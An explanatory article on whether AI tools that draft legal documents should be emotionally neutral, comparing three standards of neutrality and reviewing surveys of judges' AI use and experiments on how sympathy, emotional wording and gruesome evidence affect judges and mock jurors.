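# Emotional neutrality in AI drafting for law and the courts

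## What emotional neutrality means in legal writing, and where AI now drafts

Emotional neutrality, or affective neutrality, is the demand that emotion not steer a legal text or the person who decides a case. Lawyers have long applied it to judges, jurors and evidence. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text to predict what comes next, now draft or rewrite documents that officials read before they decide, such as police reports, summaries of testimony, research memos and parts of rulings. Any drafter has to choose between words like "hit" and "battered", but software can repeat the same preference in every file it handles. Whether courts should require control over that preference depends on what the control would involve, and "neutral" has at least three conflicting meanings.

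### Feeling, framing and relevance

Psychologists use "affect" to mean feeling of any strength, from mild liking or disliking to anger or pity. Emotional framing means presenting the same legally relevant facts in a way that makes readers feel differently about them. For example, "Cole punched Reed" and "Cole savagely punched Reed" describe the same punch but give different impressions of Cole.

"Legally relevant" is hard to apply because feelings are often facts in the case. In English law a person commits common assault by causing someone else to expect immediate unlawful force, so whether there was an offence depends partly on the complainant's state of mind. A defendant who pleads self-defence relies on having believed that there was a danger. At sentencing, the victim's distress is part of the harm that the court weighs. A drafter who cuts "he was frightened" from a summary may therefore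 remove evidence while meaning only to make the tone neutral. A rough test is whether a court could make a finding on the word. Witness evidence can show whether someone was "frightened", but a court can do little with "savagely" unless it stands for the number or force of the blows, which the draft can state directly.

The choice of facts can have a similar effect without any emotional wording. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, gives an unintended example in *Judging AI* (2025). After a long voting-rights trial, he tried out the AI document tool Merlin by asking it and an intern to summarise testimony on curbside voting, the procedure for voters who cannot enter a polling place. The intern described a wait for an election worker, a machine wheeled out to the car, and a process that can take 45 minutes or more. Merlin described a service available at every polling location,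 with trained staff and security comparable to that of indoor voting. Both summaries are calm in tone, and counting emotional words would not have revealed the difference between them, yet a reader of the intern's version is more likely to feel for the voter in the car. The comparison is imperfect because the intern worked from a single witness on a single day, while Merlin drew on several.

### The dispassionate judge and the legal controls on emotion

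The demand for emotional neutrality rests on an old ideal. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a good judge must be able to set aside fear, anger, hatred, love and compassion when judging. *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (Ehrlich, 2026), an essay for trial lawyers, gives a modern version. It lists "emotional discipline" among six components of judicial fairness, meaning that judges set aside personal sympathies and antipathies so that these do not distort the analysis. The list also includes conscience, the capacity to feel that a legally correct result is wrong and to look for a lawful way around it. On this view, judges should suppress distorting emotions and keep corrective ones. Some legal scholars defend judicial emotion more strongly.

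Ehrlich rates AI as "structurally superior" to human judges in emotional discipline because it has no sympathies to set aside, though it may have picked up tendencies from its training material. Even if that is right, an AI's draft may still not be emotionally neutral, since a text can move its reader whether or not its writer felt anything.

The law already has some controls on emotion. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value as proof. The drafting committee explained unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, commonly an emotional one. Gruesome photographs are the standard example. Because the danger must substantially outweigh the evidence's value, the rule favours admitting it. Emotional force alone is not enough to exclude evidence,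 since a photograph of a wound can upset jurors and also prove the wound.

Rule 403 offers less protection when documents go to a judge. It governs evidence, which does not include a clerk's memo or a software summary, and it mainly protects jurors. In *Gulf States Utilities v. Ecodyne* (1981), a federal appeals court held that excluding evidence as unfairly prejudicial makes little sense in a trial without a jury, because the judge can recognise the improper inference and disregard it. The federal rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, also do not apply at sentencing, where some of the most emotional material in criminal law appears.

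Codes of judicial conduct cover part of that gap. Under the American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which most US states have adapted, judges must act impartially, must not show bias in words or conduct, and must not let public clamour or fear of criticism sway them. Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?*, argues that a judge's use of generative AI engages several provisions of the code. But the code regulates the judge's own conduct and sets no standard for the tone of the documents a judge receives. Courts have also begun to write rules for AI. Salyzyn (2026), in *Summarize This?*, notes that the Canadian Judicial Council updated its guidelines in October 2026, a month after several Quebec courts issued theirs.

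### Documents that persuade and documents that inform

Briefs and closing arguments are meant to persuade. Within limits, appealing to feeling is part of the advocate's job, and the other side can respond. AI drafting has spread quickly in court filings. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports signs of it in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt cases, filed in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties this year, with the steepest rise among people who represent themselves. Requiring emotional neutrality in such filings would take away a means of persuasion that the law allows every litigant.

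Police reports, case summaries, memos to judges and draft reasons serve a different purpose, because readers take them as accounts of what happened or of what the parties argued. The parties usually never see a memo or a draft ruling, so they cannot object if its wording makes one of them sound brutal. The case for requiring neutrality is strongest for these documents. Victim impact statements, in which victims or their families tell the sentencing court about the harm a crime did, fit neither group well because they inform the court but the law invites their authors to speak with feeling.

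Software also blurs the line between the two groups, because it often builds informing documents from persuading ones. In a second test, Rodriguez had Merlin draft findings and legal conclusions on a free-speech claim from the full trial record, including the briefs. The draft applied the legal standard the plaintiffs had proposed. Rodriguez had independently reached the same standard, but suspected that Merlin defaulted to it only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. In *Reimagining justice* (Butler, 2026), Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, raises a similar worry that an AI tool asked for the legal framework in an employment discrimination case may lean on articles from the defence side, because larger firms publish more. Braswell calls the result "a subtle tilt in perspective" and thinks it is harder to detect than an invented citation.

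Both judges are experienced users who suspect that the volume of text can tilt a summary, but neither measured the effect. If volume can, heated text might too. Ehrlich, however, thinks emotional appeals are unlikely to affect an AI reader, but offers no test.

### Three standards and one assault

A requirement of emotional neutrality for informing documents could demand any of the following.

- **Tone fidelity:** the draft carries the emotional content of its source and neither adds to it nor removes it.
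- **Flat tone:** the draft contains as little emotional language as possible, whatever the source contains.
- **Even treatment:** the draft describes the opposing parties with the same degree of warmth or harshness for comparable facts.

Suppose two men, Cole and Reed, argue outside a bar. Both agree that Cole then punched Reed twice in the face. Reed tells the police, "I was absolutely terrified of him." Cole tells them, "I was afraid of him, so I hit him." An AI system has to put both accounts into one sentence of a case summary.

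| Version | Tone fidelity | Flat tone | Even treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cole punched Reed twice in the face; Reed said he was absolutely terrified of Cole, and Cole said he hit Reed because he was afraid of him. | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 2. Cole punched Reed twice in the face. | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Cole punched Reed twice in the face; each man said he was afraid of the other. | Fail | Fail | Pass |
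| 4. Cole savagely punched Reed twice in the face, leaving him absolutely terrified, though Cole claims that he was the one who was afraid. | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Version 4 clearly fails. It adds "savagely", which neither man said, and states Reed's terror as a fact while presenting Cole's fear as only a claim. None of the other three versions passes every test either.

Version 1 is faithful, so it reproduces a difference in how the two men talk. Whether that should count as uneven depends on whether their fears were comparable. Reed may have been much more frightened than Cole, or Reed may use strong language about everything while Cole understates his fear. The drafting system cannot determine which explanation is right, and the table's "Fail" is based on the second. Version 3 evens out the two accounts by weakening Reed's, and if Reed's terror was real, the court has lost information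 it might need at sentencing.

Version 2 is arguably the most damaging of the three, although it looks the safest. It scores well on two standards because it mentions nobody's feelings. It cuts a sentence about each man, but the cuts mostly hurt Cole, because his fear was his defence. A draft can therefore be even in tone and still treat people quite unevenly in substance.

Tone fidelity therefore conflicts with flat tone whenever the source contains emotion. It also conflicts with even treatment whenever one party speaks more vividly than the other, which must be most of the time in criminal cases. Flat tone and even treatment are more compatible, but flat tone does not guarantee even treatment. A summary in which Reed "stated" and Cole "claimed" contains no emotional language but is still less favorable to Cole.

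The standards also differ in how they can be checked. Software can check for flat tone by counting words against an emotion lexicon, a dictionary that labels words with emotions. Checking tone fidelity requires comparing the draft with its source. Checking even treatment requires a comparison between parties, for instance by swapping their names or genders and seeing whether the wording changes. Flat tone is the easiest of the three to measure, and there is some risk that institutions will adopt it for that reason.

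### Where AI drafts today

At the start of a criminal case, some police forces use software that turns body-camera audio into a first draft of the officer's report. Until this year, much less was known about how judges use AI. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, including Rodriguez, surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal judges in the courts they studied (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Of the 112 who responded, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. The most common use was legal research, at 30.0%.

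According to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 7.3% of the judges who answered the question (eight of 110) use AI to summarise text or audio, and 5.5% use it to prepare case timelines. Two judges (1.8%) use it to draft documents that they file in cases, such as orders and opinions. With so few responses, sampling error alone means the true share who use AI for summaries could be anywhere from about 4% to 14%, and that range does not account for the judges who ignored the email.

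The 7.3% figure may be an undercount. Another 15.5% of judges reported using AI to review documents, which includes asking questions about them, and the answer to a question about a long document is often effectively a summary. When Jaitley and colleagues grouped reviewing, summarising, analysing and preparing timelines together, the share rose to 31.8%. Fifteen judges reported using particular AI tools at work but later answered that they do not use AI in their work. Judges also reported somewhat more AI use by their clerks and other staff than by themselves, and some did not know about their staff's use. One judge allows AI in chambers only within research tools and "only to summarize voluminous materials".

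Practice may be shifting quickly. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez ruled out, for now, using AI to draft any order that the court would file. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Rodriguez was sometimes doing so, in familiar areas of law and after reaching a decision. *Judicial use of generative AI*, a project of the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute, included interviews with 13 early adopters. Some of them have also tried drafting opinions with AI, again only after deciding for themselves, according to Law360 Canada's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Others use it to make drafts more readable or to summarise rulings for the public.

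Deciding the case before reading an AI draft of the ruling is a sensible precaution, because it keeps the draft's tone from influencing the outcome. It does not protect against the tone of an AI summary or timeline that the judge reads before deciding, so the modest figures on summarising matter more to emotional neutrality than the more striking ones on drafting.

State courts seem different, at least on the surface. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) surveyed 116 state and local judges and court staff, who named drafting and editing documents as their most common uses of AI. The respondents included administrators and IT staff, so much of the drafting may be of letters and notices. The Institute is also part of a company that sells AI tools to courts. Still, most respondents who use AI rely on public chatbots such as ChatGPT, and just over 10% said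 that their court had built AI into its operations. Much of the drafting therefore seems to be done by individuals on their own, outside any system that a court has chosen and could test for tone.

Some courts are buying or building their own AI tools. In March 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a year-long pilot, limited to certain civil motions, of an AI tool for judges made by the start-up Learned Hand. The company told Wu that trial courts in 10 states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use its product. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an assistant, designed with courthouse attorneys and judges, that checks debt-collection files against legal requirements and gives recommendations with quotations from the filings. This kind of checklist leaves little room for emotional tone.

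Outside the United States, one Canadian court lets its law clerks consult but not cite AI-generated case summaries on the legal database CanLII, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*. China has gone furthest towards having software write the judgment itself. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe national and local programmes there that generate draft judgments in certain contexts.

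## Experiments in which judges ruled on sympathetic and unsympathetic parties

How much the tone of an AI draft matters depends partly on how well judges can set their feelings aside. In *Gulf States*, the appeals court assumed that they can. Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, and the law professors Rachlinski and Guthrie tested that assumption on about 1,800 judges from the United States and Canada in *Heart Versus Head* (2015).

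Between 2008 and 2013 the researchers gave talks at 18 judicial training sessions, under vague titles such as "judicial decision making". Before each talk they handed out an anonymous questionnaire with three to five short hypothetical cases, and nearly everyone completed it. Each case had two or more versions that posed the same legal question, and each judge was randomly assigned one. If the groups' rulings differed by more than chance would explain, the cause had to be whatever changed between the versions. The researchers describe this as varying one factor, but that factor often combined several facts about a person, such as age, job and criminal record.

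### A forged visa and a late affidavit

In the largest experiment, 508 judges had to decide whether a Peruvian man had forged an identification document when he bought a forged US entry visa and pasted it into his genuine passport. Half of the judges read that he wanted to earn money for a liver transplant to save his nine-year-old daughter. The other half read that a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen its money, a version the researchers label "killer".

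Of the judges who answered, 44% (102 of 234) ruled that the father had committed forgery, and 60% (154 of 257) ruled that the killer had. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.0003). The man's reason for travelling is not part of the offence, so it should have made no difference. The gap was 16 points among experienced judges and 13 among new ones, so experience did not reduce it. Wistrich and colleagues point out that the two men were extremely different and that most judges would still have ruled the same way on both.

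The 100 federal trial judges in this group decided the forgery question as part of sentencing. A finding of forgery raised the recommended range from 0–6 months to 6–12 months, and each judge then chose a sentence.

| Ruling | Father: average sentence | Killer: average sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Not forgery (0–6 months) | 2.9 months (20 judges) | 5.3 months (21 judges) |
| Forgery (6–12 months) | 5.2 months (19 judges) | 7.9 months (36 judges) |

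The father's average in the bottom row is below the range because several judges went under it. Giving the killer a longer sentence is defensible, since judges may weigh a defendant's motives at sentencing. Wistrich and colleagues argue that the federal judges could have expressed all their sympathy through the sentence, but also let it affect how they read the law. The results for the federal judges alone are weaker evidence that sympathy affected their reading of the law. In the table, 19 of 39 (49%) found that the father had committed forgery, and 36 of 57 (63%) found that the killer had. That gap is close to the overall one, but in groups this small it could easily be due to chance.

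The second experiment used an invented medical marijuana law and 138 judges. The law gave a defence to anyone whose doctor "has stated" under oath that marijuana would probably help with a serious condition. Police had caught the defendant with marijuana at a traffic stop, and he got his doctor's statement only after the arrest. The judges had to decide whether the statement came too late. One version of the defendant was 19, unemployed, on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend, and had mild seizures. The other was a 55-year-old accountant with three children who was dying of bone cancer.

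The charge was dismissed by 54% of judges (38 of 70) for the younger man and by 84% (54 of 64) for the older one. The groups of judges differed a great deal:

| Judges | Dismissed for the 19-year-old | Dismissed for the 55-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| New York City criminal court | 38% | 81% |
| Canadian, non-specialist | 65% | 100% |
| Canadian, criminal specialists | 74% | 76% |

The bottom row is weak evidence that expertise protects judges from sympathy. Only 36 Canadian specialists answered, too few to rule out a true gap of 25 or 30 points. The New York judges also sat in a criminal court, and their gap was the widest of all.

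### How large the effects are

Percentage points are a slightly misleading way to compare effects, because a move from 5% to 15% is a bigger change than a move from 45% to 55%. Cohen's h, named after the statistician Jacob Cohen, allows for this by converting each share into an angle (in radians) before subtracting:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, written as numbers between 0 and 1. The move from 5% to 15% gives an h of 0.34, and the move from 45% to 55% gives 0.20. By convention, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

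In the visa case, p₁ is 154/257, or 0.599, and p₂ is 102/234, or 0.436. The angles are 1.77 and 1.44, so the effect size h is about 0.33 (the rounded percentages give 0.32). In the marijuana case, the shares are 0.844 and 0.543, the angles are 2.33 and 1.66, and h is 0.67. The marijuana effect looks twice as large, but the two effects may not differ. With only 134 answers in the marijuana case, the true value of h could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.0, while in the visa case it could be between about 0.15 and 0.5.

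### Strip searches, debts, drugs and pollution

Four more experiments used other kinds of rulings. In the first, 231 Minnesota judges considered a city's policy of strip-searching everyone who entered the general jail population. The plaintiff argued that the policy was unconstitutional for all arrestees, so the plaintiff's own character was irrelevant. Even so, 84% of judges ruled for a 19-year-old student arrested at a protest over tuition fees, but only 50% ruled for a man who had attacked a liquor-store clerk with a razor blade.

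Other judges read that the same plaintiff was suing on behalf of a class of arrestees. Among these judges, support for the student was lower, at 65%, while support for the robber was still 51%. The researchers suspect that the class action made judges think of the other people the policy covered, most of whom were less appealing than the student. This is plausible, but the evidence that the class action narrowed the gap is marginal (p = 0.07).

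An earlier version of the experiment produced the opposite result. Among the 53 Ohio appellate judges who answered, 63% ruled against the policy when the plaintiff was a robber and 48% did when she was a Catholic nun arrested at an antiwar protest. Chance could explain the difference, and the researchers suggest that the judges' views about the protest may have influenced their rulings. The researchers report this result only in a footnote, but it deserves some weight because it is the one clear failure to find the expected pattern.

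The credit card experiment tested 201 bankruptcy judges, more than half of those sitting in the United States. They ruled on the case of a debtor with almost no assets who had run up $3,276 on a new card during a trip to Florida, which the bank argued was fraud. When the trip was a spring-break holiday, 32% of judges cancelled the debt, compared with 52% when the debtor had gone to look after a mother with cancer. Whether the debtor was called Janice or Jared made no significant difference. The researchers concede that judges may have had a legitimate reason to rule differently, since they may have thought a person who cares for a sick parent less likely to intend fraud.

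In the narcotics experiment, a janitor at a ferry terminal failed a random drug test, and a search of his locker turned up drugs. The evidence was admissible only if his job was safety-sensitive enough to justify random testing. Judges admitted it 44% of the time when the drug was marijuana and 55% when it was heroin, a marginal result (p = 0.08). After administrative law judges in New York City showed no gap, the researchers changed the materials for the other groups, raising the value of the heroin from $4,000 to $15,000 and adding a list of contacts at a local high school. The gap in those groups was 14 points and statistically significant, but strengthening the materials after a null result makes a positive one easier to get. Throwing out evidence against a heroin dealer also harms the public more, so the judges may not have been moved by sympathy.

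| Case | Ruling counted | More sympathetic party | Less sympathetic party | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged visa | Forgery | 44% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Medical marijuana | Charge dismissed | 84% | 54% | 0.67 |
| Strip search, individual suit | Policy unlawful | 84% | 50% | 0.74 |
| Strip search, class action | Policy unlawful | 65% | 51% | 0.29 |
| Credit card debt | Debt cancelled | 52% | 32% | 0.42 |
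| Narcotics search | Evidence admitted | 44% | 55% | 0.21 |

In the last experiment, 371 state judges in Minnesota, New Jersey and Ohio set punitive damages in a case where a manufacturer had secretly dumped toxic chemicals in a lake and a swimmer suffered arsenic poisoning. The median award was $1 million against a polluter from the judge's own state and $1.5 million against one from a neighbouring state. The means were much closer, at $1.98 million and $2.15 million.

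Several features of the experiments probably make the gaps larger than in ordinary cases. Wistrich and colleagues chose close legal questions and extreme characters, and in most cases offered only two outcomes, where a real judge might, for example, convict the accountant and suspend the sentence. They conclude that feelings affect how judges use their discretion when the law is unclear, and do not claim that judges defy clear law. A later experiment, in which 31 federal judges decided a war-crimes appeal, used fuller materials. Nobody yet knows how often feelings affect rulings in real courts. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, reviewed the research on judges and found no usable estimate of the number of cases skewed by politics, prejudice or other misjudgment.

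### Facts about a person and words about a fact

The main limit of these experiments, for the question of AI drafting, is that they varied facts about the person but not the wording. None compared judges who read that the Peruvian man wanted to save his daughter with judges who read that he "desperately" wanted to save her. The results are therefore little direct evidence about emotional wording. They are more relevant to the choice of facts, which a drafter also controls, such as whether a summary of the visa case mentions the daughter.

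None of the three standards of neutrality deals with this well. Tone fidelity would keep the daughter in the summary, because she is in the source. Flat tone might keep her too, since "his daughter needs a liver transplant" contains no obviously emotional word. Even treatment compares the opposing parties in a case, so it doesn't help with a fact that has no counterpart on the prosecution's side. Cutting everything about the man's motives would stop them from influencing the legal question, but a sentencing judge is entitled to know them. The visa experiment had no version without a motive, so it is also unclear how judges would rule on such a file, or whether the gap came from pity for the father, dislike of the killer, or both.

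Chestek (2017), in *Fear and Loathing in Persuasive Writing*, came closer to testing presentation alone. In the invented case, a small furnace maker was fighting the US housing department over safety standards that the firm could read only by paying for them. Each of the 163 judges read one of nine openings to a brief, then the same neutral statement of agreed facts. One opening was neutral, and the others praised one side or attacked the other, on grounds of either character or policy. Judges tended to turn their attention to the facts after reading attacks and to the law after reading praise. Attacks also seemed to help the small firm, but could backfire when the government made them.

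With about 18 judges per opening, only very large differences in the final ruling would be distinguishable from chance, so these patterns are suggestive at best. Chestek also left out ridicule, exaggeration and hostile tone, expecting judges to spot and reject them.

### Emotional words in briefs and at oral argument

There is some evidence that Chestek was right to expect this. Ryan Black, Matthew Hall, Ryan Owens and Eve Ringsmuth studied the parties' main briefs in 1,677 cases that the US Supreme Court heard between its 1984 and 2007 terms. They used a word-counting program to find emotional words such as "outrageous" and "wonderful", then compared the counts with the justices' votes. Escalante, Black and colleagues, in *An empirical analysis of emotional language in legal briefs*, give the main results:

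| Side | Chance of a justice's vote, few emotional words | Chance of a justice's vote, many emotional words |
|---|---|---|
| Petitioner (the party appealing) | 61% | 56% |
| Respondent | 44% | 37% |

"Few" and "many" mean the 10th and 90th percentiles. The drops are about 0.10 and 0.14 on Cohen's scale, both below the usual threshold for a small effect, and are the opposite of what an emotional writer would want. The researchers think that overheated language makes a lawyer less credible. Another possible explanation is that lawyers with weak cases use more emotional language because they have less law to rely on, and statistical controls cannot fully capture how strong a case was.

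This finding is compatible with the questionnaire experiments. Black and Henion (2016), in *Flashy language doesn't fly with Supreme Court*, illustrate the difference with a client who is an elderly widow trying to keep her lifelong home. A lawyer can safely describe her that way, but should not call her an "innocent victim of a heartless system that lacks compassion". Her age and home are sympathetic facts, while the quoted phrase is commentary, and a judge can see who is making it and why.

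Neither the brief study nor Chestek's experiment tested a summary that seems neutral, so their results don't show that emotional wording in an AI summary would do no harm, or would help the party it was meant to hurt. Justices can discount the adjectives in a brief because they know its author wants to win, but a judge has less reason to discount them in a summary that seems neutral.

Research on oral argument is less useful here, because it measures emotion in what judges say. In *Justices on Autopilot* (2025), Altmann studied 822 cases from 2014 to 2021 in the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Altmann trained a language model built for legal text to label each of the judges' remarks as negative, neutral or positive, and calculated whether each judge had been warmer towards one side. Judges whose questions were warmer towards the party defending the lower court's ruling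 were more likely to vote for that party, but warmth in their statements had no significant effect.

Altmann reports an 84% chance that a judge will vote for a party when the judge's questions are one full step warmer towards that party, the distance from neutral to positive. The model's published coefficient implies a chance of about 79% when the judge is equally warm to both sides, so the extra warmth is associated with a difference of only about five percentage points. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a judge who has already decided from the briefs may be gentler with the side that will win. Altmann did not measure emotion in the briefs or in the lawyers' speech, and so cannot show whether emotional material influenced anyone.

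### Is liking a party the same as emotion?

Maroney's *Why Choose?*, a 2015 reply in the same law review, welcomes the questionnaire experiments and accepts that judges ruled differently depending on who was in front of them. But Maroney objects to calling the experiments a test of emotion. Maroney argues that they tested the "affect heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people answer an easy question (do I like this person?) in place of a hard one (what does the law require?), and that liking and disliking are only a small part of what judges feel.

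An emotion such as anger or compassion also involves a judgment about what has happened, often one that the person can explain and revise. Maroney's example is a judge who must sentence a drug addict for defrauding an elderly widow of her home. The addict wants to recover, and his children will go into foster care if he goes to prison. The judge may feel several emotions at once, each for a reason, and must decide how much weight to give each. Maroney compares this to slow thinking and argues that people can "feel fast or slow", but a short questionnaire measures only the fast kind of feeling.

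Maroney is right that the experiments cannot support conclusions about judicial emotion in general, but Maroney's own label is also an inference. Wistrich and colleagues never asked the judges how they felt about the parties, so we don't know whether the visa judges merely liked the father or had thought hard about his situation and felt compassion. The strip-search results offer a partial check. If a quick reaction to the student drove the rulings, prompting the judges to think about other arrestees should have weakened it, and support for the student did fall by 19 points in the class action. That fits Maroney's account, although the statistical evidence is weak.

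Evidence from real cases suggests that slower influences also affect judges. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a 2015 study by Adam Glynn and Maya Sen, who found that federal judges with at least one daughter were 7% more likely to side with the female plaintiff in cases about gender, such as sexual harassment, but voted no differently in other cases. A snap reaction to a particular litigant would not easily produce that pattern. Maroney suggests that love for a daughter helps a judge learn about women's lives, which would be an emotional influence many people would welcome. The voting data cannot confirm this explanation, because having a daughter could also change what a judge knows or has at stake.

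Even on the narrower reading, the experiments raise a problem for AI drafting. The judges had a page of text about a stranger and a few minutes to decide. A judge who reads a one-page AI summary before a hearing is in a similar position, at least at first, and may quickly start to like or dislike a party because of the summary. A trial gives the judge time to reconsider, but there may be much less opportunity when a judge decides a motion on the papers.

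## Experiments on jurors shown emotional evidence and emotional wording

Lawyers have traditionally assumed that emotion sways jurors and that judges can resist it, as Maroney (2016) points out in *Emotion in the Behavior and Decision Making of Jurors and Judges*. Partly for that reason, psychologists have studied jurors much more than judges. In nearly all of this work, students or members of the public act as mock jurors. They read or watch a case and then give a verdict, usually alone. Some of the experiments changed only how vividly the jurors saw or read about the people and events of the case, which is closer to what an AI system does when it picks one word over another.

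### Gruesome photographs

The most consistent evidence concerns photographs of victims' injuries. *Impact of gruesome photographic evidence on legal decisions* (Grady and colleagues, 2018) pooled the existing experiments. *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025) reports that mock jurors convicted more often after seeing gruesome photographs than after seeing neutral ones, but the effect was small. It was larger when the comparison was with no photographs. That comparison is a weaker test of emotion, because any photograph can make the prosecution's case look better documented.

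Jessica Salerno, a psychologist at Arizona State University, separated the effects of emotion and information more cleanly in two online experiments, published in 2017, with 193 and 354 adults. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* summarises them. Everyone read about the same murder, including descriptions of the victim's injuries, and saw neutral photographs. Some also saw gruesome photographs of the victim, in colour or in black and white.

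The colour photographs increased convictions by making jurors more disgusted, and the black-and-white versions did not. Both versions gave jurors the same information about the killing, so this is emotional framing in the strict sense. The direct comparison between colour and black and white was significant in the first experiment but only marginally so in the second, which weakens the evidence a little. In the second experiment, Salerno also varied the strength of the defence evidence, and found that gruesome photographs, whether in colour or black and white, made jurors who tend to notice their own bodily sensations less responsive to it.

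Van Doorn and colleagues reviewed nine experiments, all on mock jurors, to find which emotion explained the effect on verdicts. Disgust explained it in three of the six experiments that tested it, while anger, sadness and fear mostly did not. They give more weight to the three positive results because those studies had better samples, but two of the three are Salerno's. Most of the other experiments had fewer than 50 people per version of the case. One had 532 students, but a check showed that they did not find the evidence particularly gruesome, so its null result is weak evidence.

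Findings about jurors' disgust are weak support for concerns about AI drafts, because disgust is a quick response to the sight of blood and a paragraph of text may not produce much of it.

### Statements from victims' families

Victim impact statements, which the US Supreme Court has allowed in death penalty cases since 1991, produced the largest effect in this literature. Paternoster and Deise (2011), in *Heavy Thumb on the Scale*, showed potential jurors a video of a real sentencing hearing for the murder of a police officer. Deise and Paternoster (2013), *More Than a “Quick Glimpse of the Life”*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. The researchers drew names at random from a city's jury list and screened out people whose views on the death penalty would have barred them from a death penalty jury. The remaining 135 people came to a law school and watched about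 three and a half hours of testimony. For 73 of them, the video included 15 to 20 minutes of testimony from the officer's sister, who lost her composure at one point. The other 62 saw a version without her testimony.

Of those who saw the sister, 62% would have voted for death, compared with 17% of those who did not. Those who saw her also averaged 30.5 on a scale of sympathy and empathy for the victim and the family, against 18.5 for the others, and the two groups' scores barely overlapped. Paternoster and Deise found that these feelings explained part of the effect on the sentence. The order of the questions may have contributed to this result, since people answered questions about their emotions first and about the sentence last, when sympathy was fresh in their minds.

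The sister's testimony contained facts as well as feeling. Jurors learned that the officer's small daughter sat in front of his picture and told him about school, and the sister asked them for "a just punishment for an unjustifiable death". Cutting the testimony removed this content along with the tears, so the experiment cannot show how much the tone contributed. It also cannot show whether the jurors judged wrongly. Bandes and Salerno (2014) argue that whether emotion interferes with deliberation depends partly on the purpose of the deliberation, which is a legal question. If the law counts a family's loss as part of the harm, it permits jurors to give that loss weight.

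Other experiments differ widely. Deise and Paternoster describe three earlier ones, which the table compares with their own using Cohen's h.

| Experiment | Votes for death with a statement | Votes for death without | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deise and Paternoster | 62% | 17% | 0.96 |
| Luginbuhl and Burkhead (1995) | 51% | 20% | 0.66 |
| Myers and Arbuthnot, after deliberation | 67% | 30% | 0.76 |
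| Myers and colleagues (2004), statement that dehumanised the defendant | 58.5% | 60% | −0.03 |
| Myers and colleagues (2004), statement that also humanised the victim | 34% | 60% | −0.53 |

The top three rows alone would give too strong an impression. *The impact of victim impact statements on legal decisions* (2021), a review of 36 studies by Kunst and colleagues, concluded that it was too early to say whether the statements have a systematic effect. Skorinko, Laurent and colleagues report in *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* (2024) that only 7 of the review's 24 death penalty experiments found that statements led to more death sentences, although 5 of its 7 experiments on other sentences found that they led to harsher ones. This count gives a small experiment that missed a real effect the same weight as a large one that ruled it out,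 so 7 out of 24 does not show that statements are harmless.

Some experiments come closer to testing tone by comparing one kind of statement with another. In *The Impact of Angry Versus Sad Victim Impact Statements* (Schweitzer, Wilkowski and colleagues, 2017), 581 people watched a capital sentencing hearing with an angry statement, a sad one or none. The angry statement led to more death sentences than either the sad one or no statement. If that result holds up, two statements with equally strong language could have different effects, and counting emotional words would not reveal the difference.

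Skorinko and colleagues compared statements that described a large or a small impact in four experiments with 881 people in total. In the low-impact version of their murder case, the victim's father said that he was devastated and struggling to keep up at work. In the high-impact version, he described what the death had done to his and his wife's work and mental health, and said he would never get over it. The high-impact statements generally made the defendant seem more culpable, and in the fourth experiment they led to more death sentences. But the father reported more harm in the high-impact version and also used stronger language, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tone.

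### The same facts in stronger words

Few experiments have changed only the words. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006) came close to this in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, where they gave 102 Australian students a murder case with or without detailed descriptions of the wounds, and with gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. The gruesome descriptions changed neither the students' emotions nor the conviction rate. Gruesome photographs made students angrier at the defendant than no photographs did. This is the only experiment in van Doorn and colleagues' review that directly compared written with visual evidence, and the photographs had more influence.

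However, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's null result for words is much less secure than their result for pictures. About 51 students read each version of the text. With groups that small, an experiment will fail to detect a difference below about 0.4 on Cohen's h, well above a small effect, more than half the time. In an earlier mock trial that also used gruesome testimony, 34.4% of jurors who heard it convicted, compared with 13.9% of those who didn't, an h of 0.49. An experiment the size of Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's would miss an effect that large about three times in ten, so the two results may be compatible.

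In another Australian experiment covered by the same review, Thompson and Dennison made a murder case more graphic by adding adjectives and using more specific terms and verbs that evoked images. A language model might make similar changes to a police report. The 128 student participants felt more stressed after the graphic version, but no more anguished, disturbed or shocked, and the stress did not explain their verdicts.

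The last two rows of the table above also concern wording. Brian Myers and colleagues gave written summaries of a capital case to 294 adults in Californian train stations and airports. Language that dehumanised the defendant made no difference by itself. When the same statement also humanised the victim, votes for death fell to 34%, the lowest of any version. Perhaps readers felt that someone was trying too hard to sway them, as Supreme Court justices may feel about an overly emotional brief. But each group contained only about 60 people and nobody had predicted the result, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

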